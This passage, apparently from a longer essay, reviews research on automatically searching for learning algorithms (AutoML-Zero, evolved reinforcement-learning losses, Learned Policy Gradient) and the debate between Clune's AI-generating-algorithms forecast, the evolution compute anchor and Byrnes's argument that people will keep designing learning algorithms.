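In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested what search can do with less human help. They observed that designers had filled the usual search spaces with good solutions, and that this biased the results towards algorithms people already knew. They therefore set out to evolve complete learning algorithms from elementary mathematics.

In their system, an algorithm is a program with three functions. Setup prepares the memory, for example by filling a matrix with random numbers. Predict reads an example's features and writes a prediction to a fixed address. Learn runs once the correct label is available and may change anything in memory. During training, the system runs Predict and then Learn on each example in turn. It then runs Predict alone on held-out examples and measures the error. The functions may use 65 operations, such as addition, sine and matrix multiplication,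 which the researchers chose by imagining a school curriculum that stops just short of calculus. None of the operations takes derivatives, so a program that learns by gradients must compute them from the operations it has.

Evolution starts from empty programs. Each cycle picks ten programs at random from the population, copies the best one and usually mutates the copy. A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, randomises a whole function, or changes one argument of one instruction. As with AmoebaNet, the search then removes the oldest program. Each processor core runs its own population and regularly exchanges programs with the others.

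Almost all programs in this space are useless. For simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, Real and colleagues found that about one program in 10⁷ was acceptable, even after they restricted the operations and fixed the program's length. For other elementary tasks, it can be one in 10¹². Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew with the difficulty of the task. The search method clearly matters in this space, unlike in the architecture spaces.

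Such odds call for an enormous number of trials, so the researchers made each one require very little computation. They shrank the images to between 8 and 256 numbers, and each program had to distinguish only two classes. The system recorded each program's predictions on 20 fixed steps and reused the old score if it had seen the same predictions before. It also stopped training weak programs early. With these measures, each core could process between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second. At that rate, the 10,000 cores of the main experiment could process between 9 and 43 trillion programs in five days, though the actual total was probably lower because the larger tasks take longer.

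The most striking rediscovery came from an easier experiment. The researchers generated data with a small two-layer "teacher" network and let programs evolve to imitate it. When they used a single teacher, evolution simply wrote the teacher's weights into the program, which then had nothing to learn. With many teachers, up to 100, no fixed set of weights would do, and evolution arrived at a program that learns:

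h = max(0, Mx), ŷ = v · h
e = y − ŷ
M ← M + α e (g ∘ v) xᵀ
v ← v + α e g

Here x is the input, y the correct answer, M and v the weights of the two layers, and α a learning rate. The vector g has a 1 for each active unit of h and a 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The third line is exactly what backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients in a neural network, gives for the first layer. The fourth is an approximation, since the true gradient would have h in place of g. For this experiment the researchers allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixed the length of each function, so the search only had to find how to arrange those operations.

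The main experiment removed those restrictions and let evolution choose among 58 operations in both Predict and Learn. In 13 of 20 runs, the best program outperformed a two-layer network trained by gradient descent when both were tested on pairs of classes not used in the search. The best program from all the runs classified 84.1 per cent of full-sized images correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for the two-layer network and 77.7 per cent for a linear model. It also outperformed both on three other sets of images.

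Real and colleagues removed pieces of this program and retuned the rest to learn how it worked. Four pieces mattered, and all resembled techniques in the literature. The program made predictions with the sum of its weights over all of training, and it lost 4.1 points without this. It also multiplied inputs with one another (a loss of 1.5 points when removed), scaled every gradient to the same length (1.2 points) and added noise to the input (0.2 points).

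In further runs that began with a working two-layer network, evolution adapted the algorithm to the amount of training and data. With few training steps, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer. With 80 examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, but none of 30 did with 800 examples.

Even in the main experiment, people supplied the three functions, the order in which they run, the scoring and the limits on program length. Because a program processes one example at a time and can't contain loops, it can't express batch normalisation or convolution, both of which were essential to good image classifiers by 2020. People also had to repair some programs afterwards. One used the length of a certain vector as its learning rate, which happened to work well on the small images but badly on larger ones. The researchers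 had to read the code to find the line, which they replaced with a constant they could tune. This is an example of the meta-overfitting described earlier.

AutoML-Zero is the clearest candidate of its period under the test for extreme search. The search produced both the model and the learning rule, and the researchers needed experiments to work out what it had produced. But its best algorithm sorted tiny images into two classes, and the network it outperformed was of a type that specialists had long since moved on from.

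### Searches for a reinforcement learning rule

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups searched for better ways to update an agent from its experience. They differed mainly in how much of the existing algorithms they kept.

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, replaced the hand-written loss with a small neural network. It takes in a stretch of the agent's recent states, actions and rewards and returns a number, and the agent follows the gradient of that number as it would follow any other loss. To improve the loss network, they used the kind of evolution that Salimans and colleagues had applied to Atari policies, one level up. The outer loop makes V noisy copies φ + σε_i of the loss parameters φ, trains fresh agents under each copy, and applies

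φ ← φ + ( η / Vσ ) Σ_i F_i ε_i

where F_i is the final performance of the agents under copy i and η a step size. Noise that produced better-trained agents thus pulls φ in its own direction. People had fixed the policy network, the use of gradient descent and the shape of the loss network. Early in the search they also mixed in the loss from PPO and gradually reduced its weight to zero.

The tasks were simulated robots with varying bodies or goals, and on several of them agents learned faster with the evolved loss than with PPO. In one transfer test, a four-legged robot trained with the evolved loss learned to reach targets on the opposite side from all those used in the search, which suggests that the loss encoded something about reaching targets and not just a habit of walking one way. Still, each loss served one family of tasks, and there was no reason to expect a loss evolved on a walking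 robot to work for video games too, as PPO's does.

*Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) searched over programs instead of network weights. Each program computed a curiosity bonus, an extra reward that encourages an agent to explore when other rewards are rare. The search tested tens of thousands of combinations of building blocks, including neural networks, memory buffers and nearest-neighbour lookups, on a simple grid world. One of the best programs used only a few operations to train a network to predict the agent's actions and reward the agent for moving between situations in which the predictions differed. The programs found on the grid performed about as well as published, human-designed curiosity methods, or better, on a simulated lunar lander and walking robots. But Real and colleagues point out that everything apart from the bonus was still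 designed by hand, including the algorithm that learned from it.

The rule found by Oh, Hessel and colleagues in 2020, the Learned Policy Gradient, covered more ground. In most hand-written methods the agent learns a policy together with a value function, and a person has decided that future reward is the thing to predict. Here the agent outputs its policy π and a vector y of 30 numbers that have no meaning at the start. A recurrent network, the learned rule, reads the agent's experience backwards and issues two targets at every step, π̂ and ŷ. The agent's parameters then move in the direction

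π̂ ∇ log π(a | s) − c ∇ KL( y(s) ‖ ŷ )

The first term makes the chosen action more or less likely, depending on the sign of π̂. The second moves the agent's vector towards ŷ. KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, and c is a weight. Meta-gradients adjust the recurrent network so that agents trained under it collect more reward. The search therefore had to find both a meaning for y and a way to use it. The researchers found that y had come to contain information about future rewards, much as a value function does. A version with an ordinary value function imposed performed worse.

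Junhyuk Oh, Matteo Hessel and colleagues trained the rule only on toy problems: small grid worlds and chains of states with delayed rewards. They then used it unchanged to train agents on 57 Atari games, and the agents exceeded human performance on 14 of them. The rule could transfer to Atari partly because it never receives the screen or the identity of an action, only quantities that exist in every task, such as the reward and the probability of the action taken. The researchers chose these inputs, and they also fixed the form of the update and the size of the prediction vector y. The rule performed worse on Atari than the best hand-written algorithms, but it improved as the researchers added more kinds of toy problem, which encouraged the larger search of 2025.

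In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for loss functions that people could read. They represented each loss function as a graph whose nodes apply operations such as subtraction or a maximum, with the last node returning the loss. They evolved the graphs with the same age-based method as AmoebaNet and AutoML-Zero, and measured a graph's fitness by the performance of agents trained with it on simple control problems and grid worlds. Starting from random graphs, the search found temporal-difference learning, with the same squared error that DQN minimises. This is impressive, but the setup made it easier. The inputs already included the discount factor γ and a frozen copy of the Q-network, and the rest of the agent was a DQN, with its replay memory and random moves.

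A second search started from DQN's loss instead of random graphs. One of the two results that the researchers singled out, DQNReg, adds a single term:

L = δ² + 0.1 · Q(s, a)

where δ is the temporal-difference error. For a fixed target y the loss is now smallest at Q = y − 0.05, so the agent learns to be slightly pessimistic. Each target builds on later estimates that are themselves too low, and with γ = 0.99 the shift can accumulate to 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. Pessimism helps because DQN tends to overestimate: it takes the maximum over several noisy estimates, and the largest is often one that is too high by chance. The researchers had searched only on small tasks with simple inputs, yet DQNReg also beat DQN on the four Atari games they tried. Since the whole change fits in one short term, they could explain it after the fact, and they recognised a relative of corrections for overestimation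 that people had already proposed.

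## The forecast that search would replace human design, 2019 to 2020

Less than three years after the first large architecture searches, Clune (2019) predicted in *AI-GAs* that automated search would eventually take over the rest of AI design too. An AI-GA, or AI-generating algorithm, is a program that would learn for itself how to produce general AI. Clune argued partly from the difficulty of designing general AI by hand and partly from history, including the history of life. Other writers had already used evolution to estimate how much computation such a search might need.

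### The manual path

Clune calls the usual way of doing research the manual path and divides it into two phases. In the first, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time. He lists 58 candidates, including convolution, experience replay, trust regions and discount factors, and says the list is far from complete. In the second, researchers must assemble the blocks into a working machine.

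He thought researchers rarely considered the second phase. A block may work well with some partners and badly with others, so testing each one separately isn't enough. Just choosing which of the 58 blocks to include gives 2⁵⁸, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁷, combinations. Many blocks would be trained networks that are hard to inspect, which makes faults hard to trace. Science also rewards small teams that publish several papers a year, whereas assembling the blocks might take a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. The most ambitious combinations Clune knew of used six to thirteen blocks.

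The number of combinations exaggerates the problem, because engineers don't choose among them blindly. They usually add one part to a system that already works and keep it if the results improve. DeepMind tested the parts of AlphaStar one at a time in much the same way. Clune also allows that a few building blocks might be enough, as when physicists replace a complicated theory with a simpler one. He would count that as a success for the AI-GA approach, since a few simple principles would then generate everything else. This seems too generous to his side, because if people found those principles and wrote them into a program, they would have designed the learning algorithm themselves.

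### From learned features to learned algorithms

Clune's historical argument starts with computer vision. Programmers first tried to write complete vision systems by hand, and failed. They then wrote feature detectors for edges and textures, such as HOG and SIFT, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computation to let neural networks learn the features as well. The fully learned systems were more accurate, and the same approach worked on many tasks. Clune saw the same sequence in speech recognition and translation, and expected learned versions to replace hand-designed architectures, hyperparameters and, finally, learning algorithms.

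However, at every stage of the computer vision example, people wrote the learning algorithm, and machines took over only the content of the trained model. Clune's forecast extends the trend from the inner loop to the outer one, where feedback takes much more computation. A network gets a correction from every labelled photograph, but a simple architecture search gets only one score from a whole training run.

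His evidence at the outer level was a recent architecture search that had produced the best ImageNet classifier, even though many researchers had already worked on that benchmark. The classifier, AmoebaNet, won narrowly and came from a search space that people had filled with good components. The result shows that a search can improve on expert work, but it is little evidence about whether a search could succeed without that work.

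### The three pillars

An AI-GA would need three things, which Clune calls pillars. The first is architecture search. He expected it to become routine as computation got cheaper, just as training deep networks had.

The second is meta-learning, the automated search for better learning algorithms. Clune describes two main families. In one, the outer loop searches for initial parameters that let a network learn a new task in a few steps of ordinary gradient descent. In the other, it sets the weights of a recurrent network, which then learns new tasks through changes in its internal activity while the weights stay fixed. Either kind can in theory represent any learning algorithm, but the outer loop often had to compute gradients through an entire learning process, which took so much memory and computation that the tasks had to be short and simple.

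The third pillar, which Clune considered the hardest and least studied, is the automatic creation of training environments. Self-play does this in a limited way by supplying stronger opponents, but he noted that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. One of his group's first attempts at something broader was POET, which trains simulated robots on obstacle courses:

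1. Train a robot on an easy course.
2. Once it does well enough, copy the course and change it slightly, for example by widening a gap.
3. Keep the new course only if it is neither too hard for every robot in the population nor too easy for any of them.
4. Start the new course with a copy of whichever robot does best on it, and continue training on the old courses too.
5. Let robots move between courses, so that one that is stuck can give way to a better one from elsewhere.

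POET could vary only the roughness of the ground and the size of the gaps and obstacles. In a more flexible experiment, one network generated images to train another to recognise handwritten digits. A person would not recognise the images as digits, but the second network learned four times faster from them than from real images.

These experiments don't settle what the outer loop should reward. Selecting bacteria by IQ test scores would achieve nothing, because they would all score zero until something about as clever as a child had evolved. Clune preferred an open-ended search, which keeps producing new challenges and solutions without aiming directly at intelligence. He suggested rewarding environments in which agents learn faster because of their experience in other environments, but admitted that he didn't know the right reward. His later work used language models to help propose environments.

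### How confident Clune was

Clune thought the AI-GA path was more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but he had "high uncertainty" and believed either could get there first. He expected the manual path to produce better systems in the near to middle term, just as hand-designed features such as HOG and SIFT had worked better than learned ones before 2012. He also said that the manual path needs less computation, and that the amount an AI-GA needs was not yet available. He would have been much more confident in the AI-GA path if vastly more computation had become available overnight.

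An AI-GA would still need some starting ingredients, and people might choose the kinds of artificial neuron, the use of populations and the rules for moving agents between environments. Clune bet that these ingredients would be fewer and easier to find than the 58 on his list. He also rejected the label "evolutionary", because meta-gradients or Bayesian optimisation could run the outer loop just as well.

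Clune expected the AI produced by an AI-GA to be hard to understand, so a successful AI-GA would probably pass the test for extreme outer-loop search. He saw this as a scientific opportunity but also a danger, because people would have less control over the values of a system they hadn't built piece by piece.

### The Bitter Lesson

Clune also drew support from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay published two months earlier by Richard Sutton, who had introduced TD(λ) in 1988. Sutton (2019) argued that general methods able to use more and more computation had outperformed methods built on human knowledge throughout the history of AI. He wrote that human knowledge helps at first but progress then levels off, while computation keeps getting cheaper.

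He gives four main examples. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on deep search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same course 20 years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-made features.

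The lesson can be read narrowly, as advice to stop writing knowledge about chess, speech or vision into systems, or broadly, as advice to stop writing learning algorithms too, because these also contain people's ideas about how to think. The broad reading draws on the end of the essay, where Sutton says we should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world. He says these methods must be able to find good approximations, and that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us."

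His examples support the narrow reading. People wrote the chess program's search procedure, the statistical speech models and the algorithms that train deep networks. "Search" in the chess and Go examples means looking ahead through moves, and none of the four examples involves an outer loop that redesigns a learning algorithm. Even the closing passage fits the narrow reading, since "them" in the sentence about search refers to approximations of the world, and people build in the meta-methods. Sutton also acknowledges that vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, which people put there.

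The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He linked the essay to a fashion in which people still design learning networks, but give them massive computing power rather than designing more specialised structures.

The broad reading could still turn out to be good advice, since learning rules are human discoveries and the pattern Sutton describes may one day apply to them. But his examples can't confirm that prediction, because people designed the winning method in each of them.

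### What evolution proves

Clune's other main argument is that evolution, an unintelligent process, has already produced general intelligence. He calls evolution the only existence proof available. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, had distinguished two arguments that start from this fact. One is that intelligence can't be too hard to design, since evolution produced it without foresight, so engineers will succeed by some method. The other is that a fast enough computer could produce intelligence by running an evolutionary algorithm. Only the second argument supports search, and it doesn't show that search is the easiest route.

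Both arguments assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. This is difficult to check because of an observation selection effect, since we could not have observed evolution failing to produce us. Even if intelligence arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them.

How much this matters depends on a disputed point in probability theory. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of all observers. Every evolved observer has intelligent ancestors, whether intelligence evolves easily or not, so the fact that we evolved is not evidence either way. The self-indication assumption adds that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. There would be vastly more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so the probability that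 we evolved through extreme luck becomes negligible. Shulman and Bostrom remark that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

Those who reject the self-indication assumption can look at abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry, since we could exist whether or not those abilities had evolved. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently of us, and crows and elephants are also clever. Getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal therefore probably didn't require extreme luck. This evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which happened once, or the final step to human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record should make us more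 confident that human-level AI is feasible, although it does not rule out extreme luck. If luck did play a large part, repeating a single planet's history would probably not be enough to produce human-level intelligence again.

They also estimated the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Assuming about 10²⁵ neurons in all the world's animals, they arrived at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on the detail of the simulation. (Multiplying the inputs they list, 10²⁵ neurons, a speed-up of 10⁹ and at least one FLOP per neuron per second, gives a low end of about 10³⁴.) The best supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶, and they judged that even another century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per chip, would not close the gap.

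### The evolution anchor

The same idea reached a wider audience through a draft report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, one that changes the economy on a huge scale, with the methods of 2020. She based six estimates on biology. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the total computation in all animal brains since the first neurons:

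1. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. At a typical moment about 10²¹ animals were alive, most of them as simple as a nematode worm.
3. A nematode has about 7,500 synapses, and its nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second.
4. All the animals together therefore performed 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP per second.
5. Over the whole period this comes to 10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

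Larger brains hardly affect the result. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each total 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, a little less than the worms, and people didn't exist for most of the period.

Cotra did not expect AI to need this much computation. She gave a weight of 10 per cent to the anchor's hypothesis, that human-designed methods save almost nothing compared with simulating natural selection, and another 10 per cent to the possibility that AI would need even more. She gave 65 per cent to training large neural networks of a familiar kind. The figure of 10⁴¹ is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It also doesn't imply an outer loop, because a developer could use the same computation to train one enormous model.

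Critics have argued for both lower and higher estimates. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, converted the energy that Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of a human body or brain. This gave upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that an artificial evolution would have to simulate the environment as well as the brains. If the environment had to be physically realistic, simulating it could take far more computation than simulating the brains. One reader replied that very long practice at fairly simple games might be enough. Shulman and Bostrom had likewise thought that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

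### Closing a gap of 2 × 10¹⁴

Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The evolution anchor is then 10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. If training runs grow fivefold every year, they will reach it in

log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log 5 ≈ 20.5 years

A tenfold error in the starting figure changes the answer by only 1.4 years. The size of the anchor matters more. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, puts the anchor at 10⁴⁵, which contradicts her calculation and would add almost six years. Cotra allowed for errors of around five orders of magnitude, or about seven years.

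The growth rate matters most. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited in the same review, each year training computation grows 3.6-fold and better algorithms make each FLOP three times as useful. Shulman and Bostrom's older figure, for hardware alone, is a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years.

| What grows | Yearly factor | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation, fast assumption | 5 | 20 |
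| Training computation, Epoch AI | 3.6 | 26 |
| Computation and algorithms together, Epoch AI | 10.7 | 14 |
| Hardware performance only | 1.4 | 96 |

The 14-year figure fits poorly with the forecast that search will replace human design. Better algorithms close almost half of the gap in that row, and people have so far produced most of them. Anyone who expects this progress to make an evolutionary search feasible is therefore assuming that people will keep designing algorithms.

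The faster rates also depend on companies spending more each year and training for longer. According to Cotra, AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. At that price, 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost $10²⁴, roughly ten billion years of the world's present economic output. For that to cost a trillion dollars, the price of computation would have to fall by a factor of 10¹², which would take 80 years at Shulman and Bostrom's rate. Spending can rise quickly for a while, but once it reaches a limit, progress slows towards the rate in the bottom row of the table. Cold Takes, a blog that summarised Cotra's report, concluded that the anchor would probably become affordable this century if her assumed trends continued. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that her model depended on Moore's law continuing indefinitely.

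### Whether engineers must repeat evolution's waste

These calculations assume a search as inefficient as nature's, and there are good reasons to expect a more efficient one. Natural selection didn't select specifically for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and that mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. In dangerous environments, animals often died before an improved ability to learn could help them. Cotra adds that populations were as large as their habitats allowed, which was probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a very noisy test of ability.

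Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation an engineer would save by avoiding all this, but suggested it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from 10⁴¹ FLOP, saving 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶, still billions of times more than the training run assumed above. Saving 25 leaves 10¹⁶, which a 2012 supercomputer could perform in a second. This range is so wide that we can infer very little from the anchor about when a well-designed search would become practical.

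AlphaStar gives some idea of how much computation human design can save. By Cotra's estimate, its entire training used less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolutionary history. She notes that if engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. Instead, it played StarCraft II at Grandmaster level. That is a narrow skill, so we can't infer from this how much computation human design would save in developing general intelligence.

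Every proposed way to make the search more efficient also requires people to design something, such as a cleaner test of ability, a smaller population or a more suitable environment, so a more efficient search leaves more of the work to its designers. Clune hoped to limit their contribution to a few general principles, whereas Byrnes argued in 2021 that people could go on to write the learning algorithm themselves.

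## The reply that people will go on designing the algorithm, 2021 to 2026

Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, came to the dispute through Cotra's report. He recalls in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that he first doubted one of her six estimates, the genome anchor, which sets the size of the model to be trained from the number of bytes in the human genome. Those doubts grew into *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which he and readers discussed at length. He restated the case in 2022 and last revised it in March 2026. He now says the position he was arguing against is fairly rare and was more common around 2019 to 2021, before large language models.

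On that view, an automated outer process does most of the design work and finds an inner algorithm, which is then the AGI by itself and can keep learning with the outer process switched off. Byrnes doubts that AGI will be developed in a way that meets all of these conditions. If people do most of the design, search does only the tuning. If the outer process has to stay on, the system resembles a person, whose brain keeps editing its own connections throughout life. Byrnes thinks this is a very plausible form for AGI.

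### Past practice and the reason behind it

His simplest argument is that people will go on designing learning algorithms because they already do. He says a reinforcement learning paper picked at random will contain a learning algorithm that people wrote and can read. The same was true of every well-known learning algorithm in 2021, from convolutional networks to PPO. Other fields that borrow from nature also work this way. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, and chemists are trying to imitate photosynthesis, but neither group set up an artificial evolution to do the main design work.

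One commenter replied that machine learning isn't like aviation because it already relies on an enormous automated search, training. The commenter added that trained models had improved hugely while the human-written code had changed rather little. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that roboticists would probably never think of evolving a flapping wing, even if that were the best way to get one, but machine learning researchers would. He added that the human-written code had changed too, citing the Transformer.

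The fact that people have designed learning algorithms so far is weak evidence that they will continue to, because in 2011 the same reasoning would have predicted that people would go on writing the feature detectors in computer vision. Byrnes also argues that if extreme outer-loop search were the future, the projects that rely on it most should already be over-represented among the most impressive results, and he sees no sign that they are. AmoebaNet's lead on ImageNet is perhaps the closest to an exception in the years up to 2021. But Clune also expected hand-designed systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term, so a shortage of impressive results from outer-loop search fits both forecasts and can count against Clune's only if it lasts.

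Byrnes argues that machines took over the design of features but will not take over the design of learning algorithms, because automated design works best for programs that take little compute to run and are horribly complicated. An image classifier meets both conditions. It can process thousands of pictures a second, so a search can test it millions of times, and it has to capture the shape and colouring of trucks and everything else in the world, which nobody could write down. One run of a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the algorithm rests on a few general principles, such as following the gradient, expecting to see again what has been seen before, and assuming that things consist of smaller things.

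This is the best part of his case, but both halves need qualifying. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run only on tasks of a realistic size. AutoML-Zero evaluated thousands of them per second on each processor core by shrinking the task, so his argument about compute holds only if results on tiny tasks are a poor guide to results on large ones. The evidence on that point is mixed. DQNReg carried over from small control problems to Atari games, but the learning rate in one of AutoML-Zero's programs did not carry over to larger images.

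As for simplicity, Byrnes himself calls AlphaStar's learning algorithm rather complicated, and he expects AGI to need several different modules, as he thinks the brain does. He puts the whole human genome at under a gigabyte. If, for illustration, 1 per cent of a gigabyte describes how the brain learns, that is 80 million bits, or eight million lines of code at the ten bits per line assumed earlier. Large teams do write programs of that length, so people could do it, but the program would not be simple. It would still be small compared with the contents of an adult brain, which is the comparison Byrnes has in mind.

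### How much a slow run can teach

Byrnes thinks that if each run of the inner loop is a complete attempt at AGI from scratch, it would take at least weeks or months. A human brain needs years to build a common-sense picture of the world, and the first AGI algorithms would presumably be barely good enough to work. An outer loop made of such runs would yield very little information.

If each run takes a month, a search that does one run at a time and records only whether the new version beat the old one gains at most 12 bits of information a year. If it instead does a thousand runs in parallel and keeps only the best, it gains log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits a month, or about 120 a year. At that rate, it would need a little over three years to pick one design from a search space as large as the Evolved Transformer's.

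Byrnes doubts that programmers would just wait for this. They would look at what went wrong in each run, form a hypothesis and test it on a small scale. A person can learn much more from the logs of a failed run than from its score. So could a program that reads them, but this became practical only with language models.

The argument assumes that the inner loop returns only a score. A meta-gradient returns a number for every parameter of the learning rule, so a rule with 100,000 parameters gets 100,000 numbers from each update. Byrnes says in the comments that he is grouping evolutionary and gradient-based outer loops together, but they differ greatly in how much information they get from the inner loop. The Learned Policy Gradient of 2020 was a neural network trained with meta-gradients, and its 2025 successor is a better test of how far the method can go. In 2021 Byrnes could fairly reply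 that meta-gradients had worked only through short stretches of training on simple problems. But that was a limit on what people had managed to do, and it doesn't follow from the number of runs.

Developers could avoid starting from scratch by keeping the system's accumulated knowledge when they change the learning algorithm, or by writing the starting knowledge themselves. In both cases, Byrnes says, people would have to design the data structure that holds the knowledge, which would fix so much of the system that any search would again be tuning a human design. The remaining possibility is that the outer process builds both the knowledge and the means of extending it. He describes this as probably the weakest point in this part of his argument, and commenters challenged him most strongly on it.

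Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), reaches a similar view of evolution while addressing a different question. The "sharp left turn" is a forecast that training will produce an inner process that gains abilities far faster than training can add them, as human culture outran natural selection. Pope thinks the comparison fails because what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so evolution could improve only the starting point of each new learner. Training, by contrast, stores what the model learns in parameters that developers keep and copy.

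One reply is that laboratories also discard the old model when they train a new one from scratch. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before, so reusing the old one would save little. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + …, or one ninth, as much as the latest. He adds that the best way known to get ability from a fixed amount of computation is to train one large model rather than millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. Evolution shaped the starting point for learning because there was nowhere else to store improvements, so Pope's argument removes one reason for expecting an evolution-like outer loop. It doesn't show that people will always write the learning algorithm.

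### Counting the bits

Byrnes says that search contributes at most a few dozen or a few hundred bits of information to the source code of a typical learning algorithm. His claim is unusually easy to check because he gives numbers, and he offers three examples from the searches of 2019 to 2021.

| Search | Byrnes's count | What the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer | 385 bits | Size of the search space |
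| Loss functions of Co-Reyes and colleagues | At most 104 bits | His own estimate of the size of the search space |
| AutoML-Zero | 16 lines | Effective length of the evolved program |

The first figure matches the one worked out earlier from the size of the search space. The second corresponds to a space of 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹, loss functions. Byrnes does not show his working and adds "if I calculated right". The second figure looks like a loose upper limit on what the search contributed to DQNReg. The search started from DQN's loss and added one term, which takes a multiplication and an addition. If each operation is one of 32 kinds and draws its two inputs from 16 candidates, specifying it takes 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 bits, so the whole change takes 26 bits.

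AutoML-Zero's 16-line program can be measured in the same way. With 65 operations to choose from and, say, 16 possible addresses for each of three arguments, a line carries about 18 bits and the program about 290. This is fewer than the Evolved Transformer's 385, but the bit counts don't reflect that AutoML-Zero had to find a way of learning, while the Evolved Transformer search only rearranged the layers of a network that already learned well. Byrnes also says that the AutoML-Zero team had no trouble understanding the program. That is too strong, since they needed experiments to understand it, but they did succeed, and no trained network with millions of parameters has been understood so quickly.

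Byrnes compares the 385 bits with the human-written code, including the code for matrix multiplication, for computing gradients automatically and for moving data between processors, and next to that code 385 bits is tiny. But every neural network needs such code, good or bad, so it can't explain why one learning algorithm is better than another. The Transformer's designers didn't have to invent matrix multiplication in 2017 either. A fairer comparison would count only what was new in a particular advance. If the Transformer's new parts took 100 lines, at ten bits a line, people contributed 1,000 bits. The Evolved Transformer search then added 385 bits by choosing among alternatives. By that count search still contributed less than people did, but by a factor of about three instead of many thousands.

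Which count to use depends on the claim. Byrnes set out to refute the forecast that a search would build AGI from nothing. Such a search would also have to find the gradients, or something just as good, so the whole program counts as human work. It should not all be counted that way in a dispute about what drives progress from year to year, because the total makes search look less important than it is.

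In the comments on the 2021 post, one reader accused Byrnes of attacking a straw man. The reader said Byrnes had ignored Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, Clune's AI-GAs, AutoML-Zero and much other work on evolving learning rules, and had dismissed the agents in AlphaStar's league as tweaks to a few settings. The reader also argued that the paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues showed evolution inventing temporal-difference learning, the kind of thing Byrnes had said never happened.

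Byrnes thanked the reader for the references but kept his view. He guessed that to run the algorithm Co-Reyes and colleagues found, he would first have to write many thousands of lines of ordinary reinforcement learning code, and only then add their loss function. He also argued that temporal-difference learning was among the options because the researchers had made sure their search language could express existing algorithms. He is right about that, but the search still had to pick it out of 2 × 10³¹ alternatives, starting from random ones. Byrnes did not address this point or the league.

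He read Sutton narrowly, and asked whether the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer was a step towards AGI or just another hand-made chess evaluation. Few people would choose the second answer, and the Transformer is a learning algorithm that people designed.

Another commenter expected training to decide the large-scale structure of future systems, much as evolution laid out the hundreds of regions in the human brain. Byrnes replied that specifying such a layout might take hundreds or a few thousand bits, and that automated architecture search could well supply some of them. Even if people then had no idea why the learning rate was 1.85 in one region and 1.24 in another, he would still call the algorithm human-designed, because they would know how it learned. He suspected that he and the commenter disagreed mainly about words.

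That is partly right, and Byrnes concedes a lot. He thinks it quite plausible that an automated search will set many or all of the adjustable parameters in an AGI's code, including its learning rates, parts of its architecture and the relative strength of its built-in drives. He told his first critic that "we might be just a few more outer-loop searches away from AGI", though he doubted it. Someone who measures progress by performance gains could accept all of this and say that search had driven the final advance.

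### A learning algorithm that nobody wrote

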